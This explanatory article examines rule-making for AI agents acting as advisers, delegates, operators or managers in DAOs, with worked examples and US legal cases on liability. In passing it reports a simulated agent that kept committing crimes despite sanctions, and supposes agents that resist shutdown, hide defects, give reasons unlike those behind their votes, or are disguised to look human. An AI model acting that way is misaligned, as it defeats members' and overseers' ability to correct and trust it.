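# Rules for AI agents in decentralised autonomous organisations

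## What DAOs are and what AI agents do in them

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) makes decisions by a vote of its members and keeps its money and rules largely in programs on a blockchain. DAOs set interest rates for lending services, pay for scientific research, back start-ups and buy art. Some now also use AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and take actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. An agent may summarise proposals, vote on them, trade the DAO's assets or pay its bills. A DAO that allows this needs agent rules, which apply to its AI agents rather than its human members.

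A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so that no single party can quietly change an entry. A smart contract is a program on that ledger that runs as written when its conditions are met. Hassan and De Filippi (2021), in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, observe that "DAO" now usually means an organisation made of smart contracts on an existing blockchain. Some writers, however, count Bitcoin as the first DAO.

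A DAO's code runs as written, including any mistakes in it. In 2016 an attacker used a bug in the contract of an investment fund named The DAO to take a large sum from it. Most of the community around Ethereum, the blockchain the fund ran on, agreed to alter the ledger so that contributors got their money back. A minority objected and kept the unaltered ledger going as Ethereum Classic, as Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues (2026) recount in *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI*. Code therefore enforces a DAO's decisions only while enough people accept the results.

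### How a DAO reaches a decision

Members hold governance tokens, digital units that carry votes and can usually be bought and sold. Most DAOs count one vote per token, as Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025) explain in *Slaying the Dragon*, so members with more tokens have more votes. The treasury consists of the tokens and other assets that the DAO owns, and smart contracts release money from it when the DAO's rules allow. A quorum is the minimum voting power that must take part for a result to count.

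A holder who does not want to follow every proposal can lend voting power to a delegate. The holder keeps the tokens, as Droll, Kaushik and Messias note in *A Value-Based Delegation Framework For Inclusive Community Representation*. Because few holders vote, a delegate with the voting power of a small share of the tokens can cast a large share of the votes.

A proposal usually starts as a document. Its author explains the purpose, specifies the change, posts the text publicly and revises it while other members comment. Some DAOs screen proposals before a vote. In House of Stake, the governance system of the NEAR blockchain, anyone may submit a proposal but a committee screens it first, according to NEAR's *About the House of Stake category*. The vote can take place on-chain, where a smart contract applies the voting rules and voters pay transaction fees, or off-chain on a website such as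 Snapshot. Off-chain voting is cheaper and easier, but somebody still has to carry out the result, and Balietti and colleagues list as one of its risks that a DAO may not honour the vote.

Many decisions pass through both. In 2026, ENS DAO, which governs a naming service for blockchain addresses, used both to approve a scheme to move voting power from idle wallets to active delegates. Members discussed the scheme on a forum, approved it on Snapshot, and then passed a second, executable proposal on-chain. That proposal, avsa.eth's *Delegation Incentives Program* (2026), transferred 90,000 ENS tokens and 5 ether from the treasury to a wallet that needs several stewards' signatures. The stewards then had to distribute the money over the next three months, so even with an executable vote, much of the work came after the code had run.

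Often there is a last chance to object before a decision takes effect. Polkadot is a blockchain network whose token holders control treasury spending and upgrades by vote, as Prebys (2025) describes in *Q3 2025 Polkadot DAO recap*. On Subsquare, a website that tracks those votes, the record of one referendum in the class for big spending, Subsquare's *Faulty pre-image, sorry! Please disregard*, shows a decision period of 28 days and a confirmation period of seven. During confirmation a proposal must stay above two thresholds, one for the share of votes in favour and one for the share of all tokens behind it, so late opposition can still sink it. (This particular proposal was a botched submission. It drew 10 DOT, Polkadot's token, in favour and about 30.7 million against.)

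Under optimistic governance, a proposal passes unless enough members object before a deadline. This saves voters effort, but Ballandies and colleagues point out that a contentious proposal may get too little scrutiny.

### Automation at the centre or at the edges

Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, tried to define "DAO" before most DAOs existed. In *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*, Buterin (2014) wrote that a DAO has "automation at the center, humans at the edges". It makes decisions for itself, in some fashion, and hires people for tasks that the software cannot do. It also has internal capital, which is valuable property of its own that it can use to reward them. In a plain decentralised organisation, humans at the centre make the decisions and code enforces them. A full artificial intelligence would need no humans at the centre or the edges. Buterin used the label "plain old robots"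 for the reverse of a DAO, with humans at the centre and automation at the edges.

Because these lines blur in practice, Buterin offered a test based on what happens when a majority of members band together to steer the organisation. A decentralised organisation is meant to work that way, but in a DAO it is a fault. Bitcoin mostly counted as a DAO on this test, except in 2013, when a software mismatch split its ledger in two. The operators of the large mining pools (groups that combine their computing power to add entries) agreed in an online chat to back one branch, which overtook the other within six hours. The community accepted this, so people were briefly in charge.

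Most organisations now called DAOs fail the test because they ordinarily decide by majority vote. Humans are at the centre of these organisations, and software strictly carries out their decisions. An AI agent can enter a DAO at the edge, where it carries out what members have decided, or at the centre, where it takes part in deciding or replaces the members altogether. The rules an agent needs depend at least as much on its position as on the ability of its underlying model.

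### Four roles for an AI agent

An **adviser** summarises or drafts, and people decide. This is the most familiar of the four uses. *SoK* (2025), a survey of AI agents for blockchains, lists proposal summaries, moderation of discussions, help with voting and prediction of outcomes. *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* reports that GovGPT, a governance assistant that the engineering firm Bleu built with a grant from the Optimism Collective, was still live in spring 2026. It also reports that x23.ai, which offered summaries and data on delegates across 29 DAOs, closed in September 2025. The Cardano Foundation has a beta tool for the same kind of work, called Proposal Examiner.

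AI agents that advise voters mostly play a peripheral role in a DAO's decisions. But an adviser becomes more central if most voters read only its summary, since, as Buterin remarked, controlling all the information behind a decision is hard to tell apart from making the decision.

A **delegate** votes with power that token holders have lent it. The DeGov Agent is a current example. According to DeGov's documentation, holders delegate to it by clicking a button on its profile and approving a transaction. From then on, the agent analyses proposals and votes before each deadline, giving reasons that draw on the proposal's text, members' comments and poll sentiment. *Does IOTA plan to explore Agentic Delegators?*, DeGov's pitch to a prospective customer, lists ENS DAO and Lazy Summer Protocol as live uses. The pitch is good evidence that the agent exists, but weaker evidence of how well it votes.

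Cybergov, an experiment on Polkadot, is better documented. The Web3 Foundation lent it voting power under a programme whose last round ran from 1 September 2025 to 15 January 2026, according to Subsquare's *Decentralized Voices*. Karim Jedda's application, in *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5*, describes three language models that receive the same brief but different instructions. One is told to prioritise Polkadot's long-term growth, another the health of the treasury and developer activity, and the third security and decentralisation. The system votes yes or no only if at least two models agree, and otherwise abstains. Individual models can also abstain. In one vote, according to Cybergov's published reasons, the model focused on the treasury abstained because the proposal was a correction notice that asked for no money.

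Jedda's *Cybergov V0* (2025) argues for using three models as one might argue for a jury: if each is right more than half the time and they judge independently, a majority of them will be right more often than any one. The arithmetic is sound, but the gain is modest. If each model is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, so models that are each right 60 per cent of the time produce a majority that is right about 65 per cent of the time. Independence is also a strong assumption for models that read the same brief and probably learned from much of the same text. The three models also have different aims, so they are not quite answering the same question.

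An **operator** moves funds or sets parameters, such as the interest rate on a lending service. Ballandies and colleagues report that SingularityDAO and ElizaOS use AI agents to execute trades automatically as they adjust portfolios. Operators vary widely in how much they decide. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes a treasury design in which several strategy agents compete to propose investments and several risk agents review the proposals, forfeiting a stake if they are negligent. A single execution agent, which has no say over strategy, then carries out whatever meets the conditions on the blockchain. That executor hardly needs to be an AI agent, since a smart contract could do most of its job. DAOs have more reason to use an agent as operator for tasks that are hard to specify exactly, such as judging whether an invoice is genuine or whether it is a good moment to sell,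 but these tasks also give the agent discretion that needs rules.

A **manager** runs the organisation by setting priorities, making decisions and directing the people or programs that carry them out. This is Buterin's automation at the centre. The cases in *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) include Thirdfy, which has an agent as "CEO", and SentismAI, which is listed for autonomous operation of a DAO. There is little public evidence of how much these agents really decide, and a project can call an agent "CEO" whatever its role. Balietti and colleagues describe Ailve DAO as an attempt to integrate an agent in this way. It uses an agent to manage proposals and voting and to pay out funds.

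Some proposed designs give AI agents a larger role in DAOs than they have in practice. In the last of the three stages described in *QOC DAO* (2025), the system identifies the groups with a stake in a proposal and generates an AI agent to represent each. The agents score the proposal against weighted criteria, and the combined score becomes the DAO's final decision with no human review. Outside DAOs, Delaware is considering a law that would let AI agents manage companies (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) concludes that crypto and AI are still in the very early stages of meaningful integration, which seems fair for now.

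One piece of software can hold several roles. The DeGov Agent, for example, both summarises and votes. NEAR's *House of Stake Updates* lists possible tasks for a planned assistant, including helping users lock up their tokens, recommending votes, creating proposals and "voting autonomously". A DAO that approved such a tool as an adviser could find after a few updates that the tool had become a delegate. It makes sense to attach rules to the role, so that a new role needs a new approval even if the software hasn't changed.

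### The example DAO

An invented DAO will serve as the worked example throughout. It has 100 million tokens, of which members usually vote 8 million, and a treasury of 40 million dollars. It uses three AI agents:

- an adviser agent, which summarises proposals for voters;
- a delegate agent, which votes with 3 million tokens that holders have delegated to it;
- an operator agent, which pays suppliers from the treasury.

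There is no manager agent. The delegate agent's 3 million tokens are included in the 8 million that members usually vote with, so it has 3 per cent of all possible votes but 37.5 per cent of those usually cast.

Suppose a supplier asks for a new contract at a higher price. The adviser agent summarises the request, the delegate agent votes alongside the human voters, and if the proposal passes, the operator agent pays the invoices. If the summary leaves out the price rise, members who rely on it may approve a contract they would have refused, and the operator agent will then pay the higher invoices as the vote authorised.

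### What agent rules cover

Ordinary DAO governance rules set who may submit a proposal, how long discussion lasts, what quorum and majority a vote needs, how delegation works, and how money leaves the treasury. They apply to an agent that votes or spends just as they do to a person.

Agent rules spell out matters that ordinary governance rules leave unstated for people. They name a responsible party, the person or legal entity that answers for the agent's conduct. They give the agent a mandate, a written statement of what it is to pursue, for whom and within what scope, and set out how the DAO will test the agent's decisions against it. They also specify the limits of the agent's powers, the records and explanations it must provide, the terms on which it votes, and who can suspend it.

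A rule belongs with the agent rules if the DAO would not need it were humans controlling every account and making every decision. The example DAO would still need a quorum in that case, but not a rule that someone must announce when the delegate agent's underlying model changes. A cap on any single delegate's voting power would also bind the delegate agent, but it belongs to ordinary governance because a human delegate with 3 million of the 8 million votes would raise much the same worry.

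## Why rules for human members do not fit AI agents

NEAR's House of Stake has a detailed rulebook written mainly for people. In 2026, its token holders ratified six documents in a single vote. The *Resolution to Ratify a Bundle of Six Constitutional Documents* lists them as a constitution, voting procedures, a charter for the committee that screens proposals, a statement of values, a conflict of interest policy and a code of conduct.

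The *NEAR House of Stake Code of Conduct* (2026), written by Hack Humanity, a firm under contract to the NEAR Foundation, applies to everyone who takes part. It requires good faith and disclosure of conflicts of interest, and prohibits misrepresenting one's identity, buying votes and retaliating against people who report misconduct. People in governance roles must also take due care and give clear, honest reasons for their decisions. Penalties range from a warning to removal.

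House of Stake's *Interim Endorsed Delegate Charter* set further duties for "endorsed" delegates, whom the screening committee had vetted. They had to vote on at least 80 per cent of proposals, publish their reasons, log their votes and reasons within seven days, and declare conflicts. The committee reviewed them every quarter and could remove them for inactivity or misrepresentation. The charter was set to expire on 31 May 2026, and House of Stake has paused the endorsed role until the end of December 2026. These duties show how a DAO regulates human delegates, but they do not bind any delegate today.

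Each rule works only if something is true of the participant:

| Rule | What must be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| Penalties from a warning to removal | The prospect of a penalty changes behaviour |
| Participants assess and declare their own conflicts of interest | One participant is one mind, which both decides and benefits |
| Applicants show a track record, and the committee reviews it | The participant stays the same over time |
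| Misrepresentation can cost a delegate the role | A lost reputation is costly to rebuild |
| Delegates publish reasons | Others can question whoever gave the reasons |
| Moderators aim to settle complaints within 14 days | Decisions come at human speed |

### Whether sanctions deter

House of Stake wrote its code with people in mind, which is clearest in an earlier draft. That draft paired most penalties with a repair, such as an apology after a warning, or reflection and mediation after a suspension. Moderators were also to weigh the offender's intent. An AI agent can write a good apology in seconds, but moderators would learn nothing from it about what the agent will do next.

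*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which AI agents could commit crimes and receive sanctions. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Anchor's profile told it to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict, so the sanctions gave it no reason to stop. The other agents received only three sanctions in total, too few to tell how an agent with a more ordinary profile would respond.

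More generally, threats may not work on AI agents. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that most deployed systems have no lasting preferences about their own future. A call to a language model often starts with no memory of earlier calls, and any continuity usually comes from the surrounding software. Developers could make threats work by giving an agent a strong drive to keep operating, but the agent might then resist shutdown or hide its defects.

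*How to Count AIs* (2026) takes the opposite view, that competent agents do respond to liability, punishment and loss of reputation. An agent does not need training on the relevant law, provided it learns of the consequence while operating and the consequence helps or hinders its goals.

In both accounts, deterrence depends on what the agent is trying to achieve, so they conflict less than they seem to. Suppose the operator agent in the example DAO is instructed to pay suppliers on time. The threat of suspension might influence it, because it could not pay them while suspended, but a public reprimand probably would not. The DAO would have to test which penalties influence each agent, and test again when the agent's instructions changed.

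Penalties that take away access are more dependable, because an agent without a key cannot spend, whatever its goals. The same is true of a person. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) translates fines and debarment into lower scores for agents that learn from rewards. For agents built on language models, the equivalents include rejecting their outputs and restricting what they can access.

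Deterrence is not reliable with people either. Removal from an unpaid post is a mild threat, and one member who commented on the interim charter noted that its delegates had worked for about a year without pay.

### Whether one participant is one mind

Under Hack Humanity's *NEAR House of Stake Conflict of Interest Policy* (2026), a participant has a conflict when a decision gives them a benefit that other stakeholders do not share in proportion. Participants apply this test to themselves by asking whether they would gain something most others would not, how much it would influence them, and whether others would have reason for doubt if they knew.

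Requiring members to disclose their own conflicts of interest makes sense when the person who makes a decision is also the one who benefits from it. With an AI agent, those are usually different parties. The delegate agent in the example DAO gains nothing when a supplier wins a contract, but the company that runs the agent may own part of the supplier. The agent could truthfully report no conflict of its own, and members would still not know about the company's stake.

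It can also be hard to say what counts as one participant. Cybergov, the Polkadot experiment, forms a single vote from three models, while one operator can run many accounts. (Copies of one model voting together raise a separate problem for the voting rules.)

Human delegates do not always fit the assumption. House of Stake's *Delegates & Participants* names eleven initial endorsed delegates, five of which are organisations. One of these, Tané, also invests in blockchain projects and runs network infrastructure. Delegates can also have loyalties divided between DAOs. *Cross-Chain Governance Transparency*, a post on the forum of Arbitrum, another blockchain network, lists four participants active in the governance of both Arbitrum and NEAR. The post concludes that strictly enforcing conflict rules will be practically impossible for now. An agent that votes as a service for several DAOs can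 have similarly divided loyalties.

A better rule would require anyone who controls an account or profits from its votes to disclose that. It would apply equally well to an investment firm and an agent's operator, so a DAO could put it in its ordinary rules.

### Whether identity and reputation last

Applicants for endorsement had to show a record of involvement in NEAR or experience of governing a DAO. They also had to keep a consistent governance identity, which did not have to be their real name. A record is useful because most people's judgement changes slowly. But an agent's operator can replace its model or rewrite its instructions overnight without changing its address or voting history. Holders who delegated to the agent when it voted cautiously may then have a delegate that votes recklessly.

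This happens with human accounts too. An organisation can replace the employee who votes for it, and anyone can sell or lose the keys to a wallet. With an agent, though, an operator that keeps the old version can run both versions on the same past proposals and compare their votes, which is impossible with a person who has changed their mind.

Reputation also depends on how hard it is to start again. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) calls the obstacles to changing identity "identity friction" and argues that agents have almost none. A sanctioned agent may be able to clone itself and acquire new credentials. The nearest human equivalent is the phoenix company, which closes to avoid its liabilities and reappears under another name. A pseudonymous token holder can similarly start again with a new wallet.

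But neither can easily transfer other people's trust to a new address. House of Stake found that delegation mostly followed existing relationships. Only 13 ordinary delegates and 5 of the 11 endorsed ones received voting power from more than one outside address. If the example DAO expelled its delegate agent, a clone at a new address would start with no delegated tokens, and the holders of the 3 million would each have to choose it again. So a delegate of either kind has a reputation worth protecting, whereas an account that only posts on the forum can easily be replaced.

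### Whether reasons can be questioned

A published reason is more useful if members can come back to it later. House of Stake's *Co-Created Endorsed Delegate Charter v0.2.0*, a draft meant to replace the interim charter, would have required delegates to report monthly, respond publicly to concerns and attend workshops. According to the accompanying discussion notes, the extra work might put off volunteers. That work is no obstacle for an AI agent, which can answer every token holder at length and at any hour.

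An AI agent's answer to members may not commit it to voting a particular way. If a human delegate tells a workshop that she will oppose any contract without a price cap, members can hold her to it at the next vote. An agent that starts afresh with each proposal will not carry such a promise forward unless someone adds it to the agent's instructions or memory. The reasons an agent gives for its vote also may not be the ones that produced it, which is a matter for the rules on explanation.

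People also rationalise their decisions afterwards, and ordinary token holders need not explain their votes. Questioning either people or agents works best when members can check the answers themselves. For example, if a delegate says they rejected a contract because it cost more than last year's, anyone can compare the two prices.

### Whether decisions come at human speed

Reading proposals takes a person time, so a delegate who votes on 80 per cent of them has shown some commitment. An agent can be set to vote on all of them, so members would learn nothing about it from whether it met the quota. The quota might also reward it for voting on subjects it handles badly, and financial incentives make this worse. House of Stake's page on delegates mentions possible incentives for those who keep up 80 per cent voting activity, post regular updates and hold at least 0.5 per cent of the voting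 tokens. An agent could meet the first two conditions with almost no work.

The complaints timetable also works only if harm builds up slowly. Under the code, moderators aim to settle a case within 14 days. A participant then has 14 days to appeal, and can expect a decision 30 days after the original report. That is reasonable for a quarrel on a forum. But if the operator agent pays ten invoices a day and begins to misread them, it will make another 140 payments while the moderators take their full 14 days, even if a member complains at once. The code warns that on-chain actions may be irreversible.

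Agents can also speed up proposals. Ballandies and colleagues describe agents that draft proposals and submit them on-chain, which greatly reduces preparation time. At House of Stake, a proposal can take more than 30 days from submission to execution, partly because of checks. If agents submitted a large number of proposals, the screening committee would have to delay them or read them less carefully. House of Stake is testing a faster procedure alongside the existing one, which may please proposers but could leave less time to notice an agent's mistake.

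Speed matters less in voting itself, because an early vote counts no more than a late one and both take effect only when voting closes. *QOC DAO* presents its final stage, in which agents decide without human review, as a way to govern in real time. Governing in real time would remove this protection.

### Three ways to write the rules

One option is to apply **the same rules to every account**. Hack Humanity's *NEAR House of Stake Constitution* (2026) comes close, since it binds "any person or entity" that participates. It is unclear whether this includes AI agents, because the constitution defines stakeholders as individuals, collectives and legal entities. *Incentivized Symbiosis* (Chaffer, Goldston and Gemach D.A.T.A. I, 2024) supports this approach in theory. It proposes a social contract between humans and AI, with rules and incentives encoded on a blockchain. The incentives are meant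 to make following the rules the best choice for any self-interested participant, human or not. The paper's third author is an AI trading agent. The proposal is philosophical, and the paper does not test it in a working DAO.

Applying the same rules to people and AI agents is attractive mainly because nobody has to find out who or what controls an account. A smart contract can enforce a quorum or a voting deadline in the same way for everyone. Shared rules work less well when they rely on conscience, effort or embarrassment. An 80 per cent quota, for example, is a burden for people but not for AI agents.

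A DAO could instead write rules only for the humans behind the agents. *Guardrails Between Agents* supports this approach. In one of its studies, sanctions did not stop Anchor, but courts, contracts and regulation can still constrain the organisations that run agents. In another, an operator did the cheating rather than an agent. Owners have money and careers to lose, and they can change an agent's instructions.

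An AI agent may have no obvious owner. Balietti and colleagues worry that AI decisions cannot be attributed to any accountable individual or entity, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* considers agents with no identifiable owner or guardian. In the example DAO, the members themselves approved the operator agent, so a fine on the agent's owner might fall on the DAO itself. Legal liability is a separate question, and settling it would still not establish in advance how much the agent may spend or when its owner should announce a new model.

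The third option is **separate agent rules**, which House of Stake has in an early form. Hack Humanity's *NEAR House of Stake Mission Vision Values* (2026) allows AI agents to be core participants, provided they operate transparently and follow all the DAO's values. The constitution also requires automated systems deployed for House of Stake to be consistent with its governing documents. These principles don't specify what an operator must disclose or to whom.

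Other projects are working on the same problem. The survey *Web3 x AI Agents* counts 11 projects that describe rules limiting what agents may do, including Quack AI and the Covenant Foundation, and 10 that describe agents taking part in governance.

Separate rules can address matters specific to agents, such as a change of model, but they may also fix the role of agents too early. The House of Stake value on AI is titled "AI-Augmented, Human-Governed", and a forum member, Griff, objected that this limited agents too much. Griff did not want to keep reviewing proposals across dozens of communities forever. Hack Humanity replied that the role of agents could expand as the plans for AI governance progressed.

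A combination of approaches is probably best. Where a human rule also fails for people, as with conflicts inside organisations, the DAO should fix the rule for everyone. Where the DAO needs deterrence, it should put the duty on a person or company that has something to lose. It would then need separate rules for AI agents only for matters such as replacing a model, carrying commitments forward and limiting the volume of actions.

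### Agents that nobody declares

The strongest objection to separate rules for AI agents is that a DAO often cannot tell which accounts they apply to. Blockchain accounts are pseudonymous, and an address does not show whether a person or a program chose a vote. If only declared agents must keep records and accept limits, operators have a reason not to declare their agents, and the rules would mainly bind honest operators.

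A cap on agents' voting power can fail if some agents are undeclared. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) proposes that AI agents should never hold more than a set fraction of all voting power, and notes that no current DAO enforces such a limit. Suppose the example DAO sets the limit at 5 per cent. Its declared delegate agent has 3 per cent, so the DAO appears to comply. If undeclared agents control another 4 per cent, agents hold 7 per cent in total, but the public count still shows 3 per cent.

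Detecting agents would not solve this. An operator can delay an agent's votes and vary their timing to look human. The boundary between human and AI voting is also unclear, because some people will read an AI summary and think it over, while others will copy an AI recommendation every time. An earlier draft of the House of Stake code included a pledge to use AI transparently, but the ratified version omits it. The ratified version does forbid misrepresenting one's identity, though an operator who says nothing about an agent may not have broken that rule.

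Hack Humanity faced the same difficulty with conflicts of interest. In its policy, it notes that House of Stake is open to anyone and protects privacy, so members often cannot detect an ordinary participant's conflicts. It argues that strict rules without enforcement would be broken repeatedly, which would damage the legitimacy they were meant to protect. This is also a good argument against requiring every AI agent to declare itself wherever it appears.

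### Rules attached to privileges

The conflict of interest policy binds only members of governance bodies and endorsed delegates, whom House of Stake can remove from their posts. Under the code of conduct, everyone else is expected, but not required, to disclose conflicts. A DAO could treat agents similarly, by applying its rules to those that hold powers it has granted and can take back.

This works well for an office, such as a seat on a committee. The DAO can make every candidate state whether an AI system will take the decisions and who controls it. A candidate could still lie, but would risk losing the seat. The DAO only has to question a few candidates instead of searching all its accounts for hidden agents.

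**Delegated votes** are harder, because members can often delegate to anyone. By 23 March 2026, 425 addresses had locked tokens to vote in House of Stake, and 139 of them had delegated to another address. Only 56 had chosen an endorsed delegate. A rule that applied only to endorsed delegates would not have covered the delegates chosen by the other 83.

A DAO can use its delegation contract to close much of this gap. The example DAO might cap the tokens that other holders can delegate to any address at 500,000 until the address's controller has registered and declared any AI system that decides its votes. The delegate agent would then need to register to keep its 3 million delegated tokens. Its operator could try to spread them over six addresses, but would have to persuade holders to delegate to each one, which would be hard to do without being noticed.

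Treasury keys are the easiest case. A smart contract can reject any payment above a limit, whether a human or an AI agent signs it, so the limit would also apply to an undisclosed agent acting through a human keyholder. The DAO can also require disclosure of any agent's involvement before it grants a key.

This approach does not cover an agent that votes with its owner's own tokens. The exception is partly justified, because a delegate puts other people's interests at risk, while an owner who uses a bad agent shares in the loss. But the owner's share may be small. *Toward Web 4.0* cites an analysis of more than 370 proposals in Compound, a lending service, and Uniswap, a token exchange, in which as few as three to five voters could determine most results. In the example DAO, a holder with 2 million tokens has 2 per cent of the total but a quarter of the votes usually cast. If that holder's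 agent casts the deciding votes for a proposal that wastes 1 million dollars, the holder's share of the loss is only 20,000 dollars. A careless human with the same tokens could do as much damage, so the remedy, perhaps a higher quorum for large payments, belongs in the ordinary voting rules.

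## Naming who answers for an agent

Fines and lawsuits work only against someone who can pay and whom a court can reach. An AI agent may control a wallet, but under current law it cannot own the contents or be sued. Agent rules therefore name a responsible party.

Suppose the operator agent in the example DAO misreads an invoice for 50,000 dollars and pays 250,000. The supplier spends the money and stops replying. The DAO has overpaid by 200,000 dollars, and its chance of recovering any of it depends on its legal form and on what it agreed with the company that runs the agent.

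### When an agent's act binds somebody else

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another party, the principal, and under the principal's control. A contract the agent makes binds the principal if the agent had actual or apparent authority.

**Actual authority** comes from what the principal has told the agent. If the DAO votes to let the operator agent approve contracts of up to $100,000, the agent has actual authority to approve a contract for $80,000 but not one for $150,000. **Apparent authority** comes from what the principal has led an outsider to believe. If the DAO's website tells suppliers that the agent approves all contracts, a supplier who reasonably relied on this could probably hold the DAO to the $150,000 contract despite the members' limit.

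The agent cannot create apparent authority by itself, for example by assuring a supplier that it has the power to sign. But a DAO that lets its agent sign oversized contracts month after month, and honours them, gives suppliers good reason to think the agent is allowed to sign them. A principal can also ratify an unauthorised contract afterwards, for instance by knowingly keeping its benefit.

Strictly, software is not an agent in this sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US law that courts often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of its user. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets programs form contracts that no person has reviewed. On this view, the operator agent's contract is the DAO's own, so a limit on the agent's authority might protect the DAO less than the same limit on a human employee would. *Inherent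 and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) nonetheless applies principal-agent analysis to systems built on language models. It starts from the Restatements because agency and tort law vary between US states. Both approaches require a person or legal entity for whom the software acts, and a DAO may not have one.

Anyone can also be liable, outside contract, for carelessness in choosing, instructing or supervising whatever does a job for them. A developer who sold an unreliable invoice reader and the DAO, which set no limit on payments, might share the blame for the misread invoice. A court can divide the damages between them, but only after a long and expensive argument that a contract could have avoided.

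### Blaming the software

A chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a customer wrong advice about refunds, and the airline argued that it was not responsible. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument, which it described as treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

California has since ruled out a similar defence by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in their defence that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else shares the fault. The person suing still has to find a defendant, and it is unclear whether a DAO's members "used" an agent if all they did was vote to deploy it.

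Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in September 2025, would deny AI systems legal personhood and bar them from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. The bill lapses if the legislature does not pass it before the session ends at the close of 2026. Utah and Idaho already deny AI legal personhood by law. A law like Ohio's would not obviously stop a DAO from using an operator agent to pay its bills, but it would prevent an agent from holding the office that Delaware's draft would create for agents.

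LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* instead proposes that AI agents have legal duties but no legal rights, so that an agent could itself violate a statute. This might give a DAO a clearer standard for judging an agent's conduct, but it would not make anyone responsible for repaying the 200,000 dollars.

### A DAO with no legal entity

Many DAOs have never registered as a company or association. US courts have placed such DAOs in existing legal categories, although some founders hoped that staying unregistered would make a DAO hard to sue.

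In 2021 the founders of bZeroX, which ran a trading service, handed control of the service to token holders, and the resulting organisation was later renamed Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, sued the DAO in September 2022 for offering leveraged trading without registering. Because the DAO had no office, the agency delivered the court papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post on its forum. In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, Judge William Orrick accepted this form of delivery and held that the agency could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association.

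Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, so in June 2023 Judge Orrick ended the case with a default judgment. It imposed a $643,542 penalty and a trading ban, and ordered the website taken down. The judgment was against the DAO, not its individual voters. It is a weaker precedent than it looks because no defendant contested the facts, although outside groups filed arguments against the CFTC's position.

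Users of the same trading service brought a case closer to the overpaid invoice, after a developer fell for a phishing message and thieves took about $55 million. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), a federal court in San Diego let the users' negligence claim go forward on the theory that holders of governance tokens were partners in a general partnership.

*Samuels v. Lido DAO* concerns a service that pools ether to earn rewards for helping to run Ethereum. Andrew Samuels, who had lost money on Lido's tokens, sued the DAO and four investment firms over the sale of unregistered securities. Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership whether or not they intend to. In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Samuels had plausibly alleged that Lido was a general partnership and that three of the firms (Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz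 and Dragonfly) were partners in it. He dismissed the claim against the fourth, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had alleged too little about its role. A judge takes the allegations as true at that stage, so the ruling let the case proceed but did not establish that Lido is a partnership.

Being a partner is risky because each partner is liable for all of the partnership's debts. A creditor usually must pursue the partnership's own assets first, but a court may struggle to seize a treasury that only a token vote can unlock. The easiest person to sue is then a member with a known name and a bank account. That member could demand contributions from the other partners, many of whom are known only as wallet addresses.

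AI delegates make it harder to say who is a partner. The CFTC treated people who had voted with their tokens as members of the Ooki association, and participation in governance also mattered in the Lido ruling. The example DAO's delegate agent votes with other people's tokens. These rulings don't settle whether a holder who delegated to it two years ago and forgot counts as a passive investor or as someone who has voted hundreds of times through a representative.

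### A DAO with a legal entity

A DAO can avoid much of this danger by forming a legal entity to own the treasury and sign contracts. Wyoming has offered a limited liability company (LLC) designed for DAOs since 2021, and a type of non-profit association for groups of at least 100 members since July 2024. Members of either generally risk only what they put in.

The entity gives creditors someone to sue, and it can sue a supplier who keeps money paid by mistake or hold the agent's operator to a contract. These benefits depend on the DAO running its business through the entity. If the operator agent pays suppliers from a treasury the entity does not own, under contracts it never signed, a creditor can argue that the members are still acting as partners.

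Forming an entity also does not settle who answers to the DAO. If the DAO's own entity is the only party responsible for the operator agent, compensation for the overpayment would come from the same treasury that lost the money.

### Delaware's proposed AI company

Delaware may create a new type of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage. In July 2025 the state's governor signed a resolution to develop a trial programme, according to Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025). The detailed rules are in a draft bill dated 2 June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026).

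Nobody had introduced the draft in the legislature as of 19 November 2026, Quinn reported. Cyndie Romer, a state representative who sits on the subcommittee for the trial, told Spotlight Delaware that legislators would not consider it until 2027. To pass, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. It would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it.

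AICs would exist only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which a state committee can exempt a business from particular rules. Each trial could last up to 24 months. The committee could not waive criminal or consumer protection law, and a participant would not be immune from civil damages. An AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking.

An AIC would have a single member, or owner, which designates an AI agent as manager. The definition of a member includes individuals and Delaware corporations, limited partnerships, LLCs and statutory trusts. But only a Delaware entity can apply to join the trial, so an individual could not own an AIC for now.

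A DAO's token holders could not own an AIC directly either, since an AIC can have only one member. A DAO that a court would regard as a general partnership does not qualify, and neither does a Wyoming LLC or association. The example DAO would first have to form an eligible entity, such as a Delaware LLC, which could then apply and become the AIC's member. An individual would have to serve as the state's point of contact, and whoever signed the filings would do so under penalty of perjury. The applicant must also disclose key personnel's criminal convictions and civil judgments, which may deter pseudonymous contributors.

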